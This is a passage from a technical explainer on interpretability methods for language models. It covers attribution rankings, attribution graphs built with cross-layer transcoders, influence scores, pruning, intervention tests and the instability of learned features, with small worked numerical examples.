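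The drawback is that the scores are no longer shares. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so their sum has no meaning. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore does not apply to this method, because it covers only shares that add up to a total.

### What the benchmark rewards

Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of tasks and models, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The version that ranks connections between components scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

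The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked parts of the model and replaces the rest with their values from the second prompt. It then measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The score is the area under the curve of this measure as the proportion of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. If the kept parts preserved the full preference at every proportion, the score would be about 1.

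A score of 5.6 means that the selected components usually favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. This is possible because the ranking can leave out components that push against the answer. The score is strong evidence that the method finds the components it is designed to find. But a set that exaggerates the model's preference is not a faithful account of how the full model reaches its answer, because the components that weaken the preference are also part of the cause.

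Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and depends mostly on large sets. They add a second measure, which counts how often the right answer still ranks above the wrong one and gives small sets more weight. On that measure, the standard version of their method and integrated gradients perform similarly, and which one does better depends on the kind of component.

Methods also disagree about the rankings. When Arora and colleagues ranked whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the weaker gradient methods mostly matched their ranking of the heads but clearly differed on the MLPs. The stronger methods, including patching one component at a time, came closer to their rankings. The disagreement about MLPs is serious for questions about layers because each layer has only one MLP block, so an analyst using a weaker method could identify the important heads correctly and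 still name the wrong layers.

### When the best sets don't fit together

A nested ranking assumes that the best set of two components contains the best single component, but this can be false when components interact. Suppose component A always adds 2 to the output, while B and C add 3 if both are present and nothing otherwise. Then A is the best single component, but the best pair is B and C.

| Ranking | Top one | Top two | All three |
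|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| best possible set of each size | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The best single component is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is best for both sizes. If the two sizes count equally, A should come first, because that ranking scores 2 + 2, while putting B and C first scores 0 + 3. If size 2 counts more than twice as much as size 1, B and C should come first. Matryoshka Attribution makes this choice when it sets how often each size *k* comes up in training. Without interactions, the problem can't arise, because the best set of any size consists of the components with the largest individual effects.

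Arora and colleagues also tested two older methods that learn a new set of components for each size, without requiring smaller sets to fit inside larger ones. The sets were nearly nested anyway, which suggests that using one ranking loses little on these tasks. But both methods search by gradual improvement and could miss a pair like B and C. Neither component helps alone, so a search that begins with both turned off gets no signal to add either one.

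## Attribution graphs: tracing effects through a locally linear model

Patching results depend on the order of intervention because a transformer's components respond to one another nonlinearly. Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem by using a copy of the model, built for one prompt, in which most effects are linear. A researcher then traces how the copy's parts affect one another and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They developed it at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's public models.

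### From a model to a graph

The parts of the copy are features instead of layers or neurons. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few tokens and often stands for something recognizable, such as a basketball player's name or a sum that ends in 5. Single neurons are harder to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The method has six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training penalizes errors and also penalizes activity, so that few features are active at once.
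2. Replace the model's MLPs with these features.
3. Run the original model on the chosen prompt, and hold the copy's attention weights and the divisors in its normalization steps at their values from that run.
4. At each layer and token position, add an error node, a constant equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the features' reconstruction of it.
5. Calculate the direct effect of every token, active feature and error node on every later feature and on the output. These effects are the edges of the graph.
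6. Prune the graph by removing nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. Without steps 3 and 4, the replacement picks the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The original gets all of these test prompts right, but with less than 80% confidence. With those steps, the copy's output on the chosen prompt exactly matches the original's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. Even random features would give an exact match, because the error nodes would make up the whole difference, so the match isn't evidence that the features are the right ones.

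In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continues with "DAG". The graph's three main routes start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each route passes through features that promote its word's first letter in the right position, then features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

### Why the order drops out

Once the attention weights and divisors are fixed, one feature's output reaches the next feature only through linear operations. Let *a_s* be the activation of source *s*, and let *w_{s→t}* be the combined weight of all the linear routes from *s* to target *t* that don't pass through another feature. The edge from *s* to *t* is their product, and the total input to *t* is

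$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

(The formula printed in *Circuit Tracing* leaves out *a_s*, apparently by mistake, since the text describes a sum of edges.)

A source adds the same amount to this sum regardless of which other sources are already present. Its first-in effect, last-in effect and Shapley value therefore all equal its edge, and the edges add up to the total without averaging.

Suppose layers A and B from the first example each consist of one feature that passes on its input unchanged. The graph then has edges of 2 from A to the output, 4 from B to the output, 3 from A to B, and 1 from the model's input to B. The two orders assigned the 3 to different layers, but the graph shows it as a separate edge, so it doesn't have to be divided between A and B.

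But the sum describes only a feature's input, which can differ from its activation. The activation equals the input if the input exceeds a threshold, and is zero otherwise. If the threshold is 3 and two sources contribute 2 each, the graph gives each source an edge of 2. Switching on the first source leaves the activation at 0, and switching on the second raises it to 4, so each source's measured effect again depends on the order. Removing either source from the full run lowers the activation by 4, twice the value of its edge.

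Influence function regressions use a similar local approximation to get shares that don't depend on order, and they leave interactions out. An attribution graph keeps the effect of interactions on this particular run, but only within the quantities that the researcher holds fixed, so the edges don't show it. For example, no edge includes a feature's effect on where a later head attends. Ameisen and colleagues compare the locally linear copy of the model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

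### Indirect influence and the Leontief inverse

A feature can also affect the output through other features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix *P*, with a row for each target and a column for each source. As in rollout, a route's weight is the product of its edges, so *P*² gives the total weight of the two-edge routes between nodes and higher powers cover longer routes. The total influence is

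$$Q=P+P^2+P^3+\dots=(I-P)^{-1}-I.$$

The series *P* + *P*² + … equals (*I* − *P*)⁻¹ − *I*, because multiplying *I* + *P* + *P*² + … by *I* − *P* leaves only *I*. Subtracting *I* removes each node's influence on itself. The result is the Leontief inverse from the Dutch accounts without its first term. The Leontief series never ends because industries can supply one another in loops. Effects in the graph only run forward, so its series ends with the term for the longest route, and the inverse always exists.

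The description in the text is right, but the published pseudocode has a small error. It multiplies *Q* by the output weights on the wrong side, which gives the output's influence on the other nodes instead of their influence on the output. The printed version would make every score zero.

Applied to layers A and B, the formula gives these results:

| Node | Direct influence | Indirect influence | Total | Total × 6 |
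|---|---|---|---|---|
| model's input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 5 |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 4 |

A provides 2 of the output's 6 directly, and three quarters of B's input. Scaled to the actual output, A scores 5 and B scores 4, the same as their conductances, so A's effect through B is again counted twice. Influence is useful for ranking nodes, but this double counting means it does not divide the output among layers. Taking absolute values also removes the signs, so a feature that works against the answer can score as highly as one that supports it.

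### What pruning and error nodes leave out

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph explains. Completeness is the proportion of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features rather than error nodes, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens. The table compares two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone". In a per-layer transcoder, each feature writes to only one layer.

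| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. Per-layer transcoders probably do worse on the stricter score because their paths are longer, so errors can enter at more points.

Smaller graphs are less complete. For another acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. The method can also fail entirely on unusual prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

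Most of the computation goes into training the cross-layer transcoder, before any graph is made. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the algorithm to Qwen-3 models, reports that making a graph takes from a few seconds to a minute or two when the algorithm traces only the 7,500 most influential features.

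### The missing attention patterns

The largest gap in the graph comes from freezing attention. The graph includes the information that attention moves between positions, but not why the model attended to those positions. For example, suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally", but no edge shows that attention selected that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer to the letter B and not to the fact that 1945 is the right year.

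Adding attention back also reintroduces the problem of order. A head's raw score for attending from one position to another is a product of two vectors, one from each position, so it is a sum of interactions between pairs of features, with one feature from each position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by these interactions and adds them to the graphs. Reporting each interaction separately, as Biewen recommends for economic decompositions, avoids dividing its effect between the two features, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

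Attribution graphs also omit features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan does not include the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

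### Testing the graphs by intervention

An attribution graph describes a copy of the model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked it against interventions in the original. For 20 prompts, they turned off each feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature's activation changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores averaged 0.72. A feature's influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did, so the indirect paths in the graph are informative.

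A second test covered the copy as a whole. The researchers made the same small change in the copy and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, these changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects became especially unreliable, possibly because the copy's fixed divisors can't adjust when the stream changes.

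These tests are less demanding than they may seem, because the researchers also held attention patterns fixed in the original model, so effects through attention could not count against the graph. They also note that with attention fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, since both measure the same linear effect. An intervention mainly tests whether the effects continue through further features as the graph predicts.

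Tests on individual prompts give the most concrete evidence. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has separate routes for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the other mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91. These results are good evidence for two partly separate routes but don't confirm the sizes of the edges. Setting features to zero often had too little effect to change the answer, so the researchers reversed or exaggerated them. They usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

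### Graphs over the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build attribution graphs without a separate replacement network. They split each of the model's weight matrices into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. For a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, they found about 10,000 such parts in use, of which about 205 matter at a typical token position. The edge from part *s* to part *t* is

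$$\left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right)^{*} a_s\,g_s,$$

where *a* is a part's activation and *g_s*, between 0 and 1, estimates whether the model needs part *s* on this prompt. The star means that the derivative excludes effects that pass through other parts.

Unlike the edges in *Circuit Tracing*, these edges pass through the model's own nonlinear functions, so they need not sum to the target's value. If a target multiplies inputs of 2 and 3, each input's derivative times its value is 6, so the two edges sum to 12 although the target is 6. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that such gradients measure interaction strength only near the current activations and may not represent a part's effect when activations change more. For example, when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the gradient is close to zero even if removing an earlier part would have a large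 effect.

A graph can depend heavily on the state of everything outside it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction found six, which give "her" a probability of 0.895 when the other parts are off. But when an optimizer turned some of the other parts back on in the most harmful combination it could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that guarded against such combinations needed 150 parts, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but the model also uses many others to suppress competing predictions.

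We can check the effect of removal order directly in one of their experiments. The prompt contains two letters after an opening angle bracket, and the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one part in the third layer lowers this to 0.243, removing one in the fourth lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The table gives the resulting drops in probability p and in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

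| Measure | Third-layer part: removed first, second | Fourth-layer part: removed first, second |
|---|---|---|
| probability | 0.304, 0.112 | 0.389, 0.197 |
| log-odds | 1.32, 1.36 | 1.86, 1.90 |

Each part's effect on the probability is about two to three times as large when that part goes first, but its effect on the log-odds hardly depends on the order. Almost all of the interaction on this prompt therefore comes from the scale used to measure the output rather than from how the two layers work together.

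### Other features, other graphs

A graph also depends on which features the researcher has trained, and training can produce different features from the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values of sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders that learn features by reconstructing activations. In one case with 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both versions.

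Transcoders have the same problem to varying degrees. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each of several methods twice and measured the average similarity between each feature and its closest match in the other run, where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones, each trained in the usual way. It was about 0.5 for the directions that the weight parts in their own method read and write. They suspect there may be many equally good decompositions and no single correct one.

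Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The other features have weak individual effects and often reflect a group of directions that does reappear, but is divided into features differently in each run.

Dividing a group differently matters less for linear edges than for Shapley values. If two sets of features reconstruct the same vector, their edges to a given target have the same total. Their influence scores can still differ, because those use absolute values. If a target receives 5 and −4 from two features and 1 from a third, the third has a tenth of the influence on the target. If another transcoder learned a single feature in place of the first two, with a net edge of 1, the third would have half.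 Pruning relies on these scores, so the two graphs could keep different nodes.

The type of transcoder also affects which layers get credit. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, per-layer transcoders give a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduces them to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide steps the original model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a small model whose computation is known. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the model's behavior but replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, which common penalties on activity can encourage. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that the two types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same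 behavior in real language models.

The same thing could happen with layers A and B. Per-layer features would write 2 at A and 4 at B. A cross-layer feature at A could instead write 2 to A's output and 3 to B's, leaving a feature at B to write the remaining 1. Both versions reproduce each layer's output exactly, but the first gives A and B direct effects of 2 and 4, and the second gives them 5 and 1. These are the two sequential decompositions, and here the choice between them depends on how the transcoder was trained. A researcher can tell the versions apart by removing A's output from the stream just before B reads it. B's output then falls from 4 to 1 in the original model but stays at 4 in the cross-layer copy.
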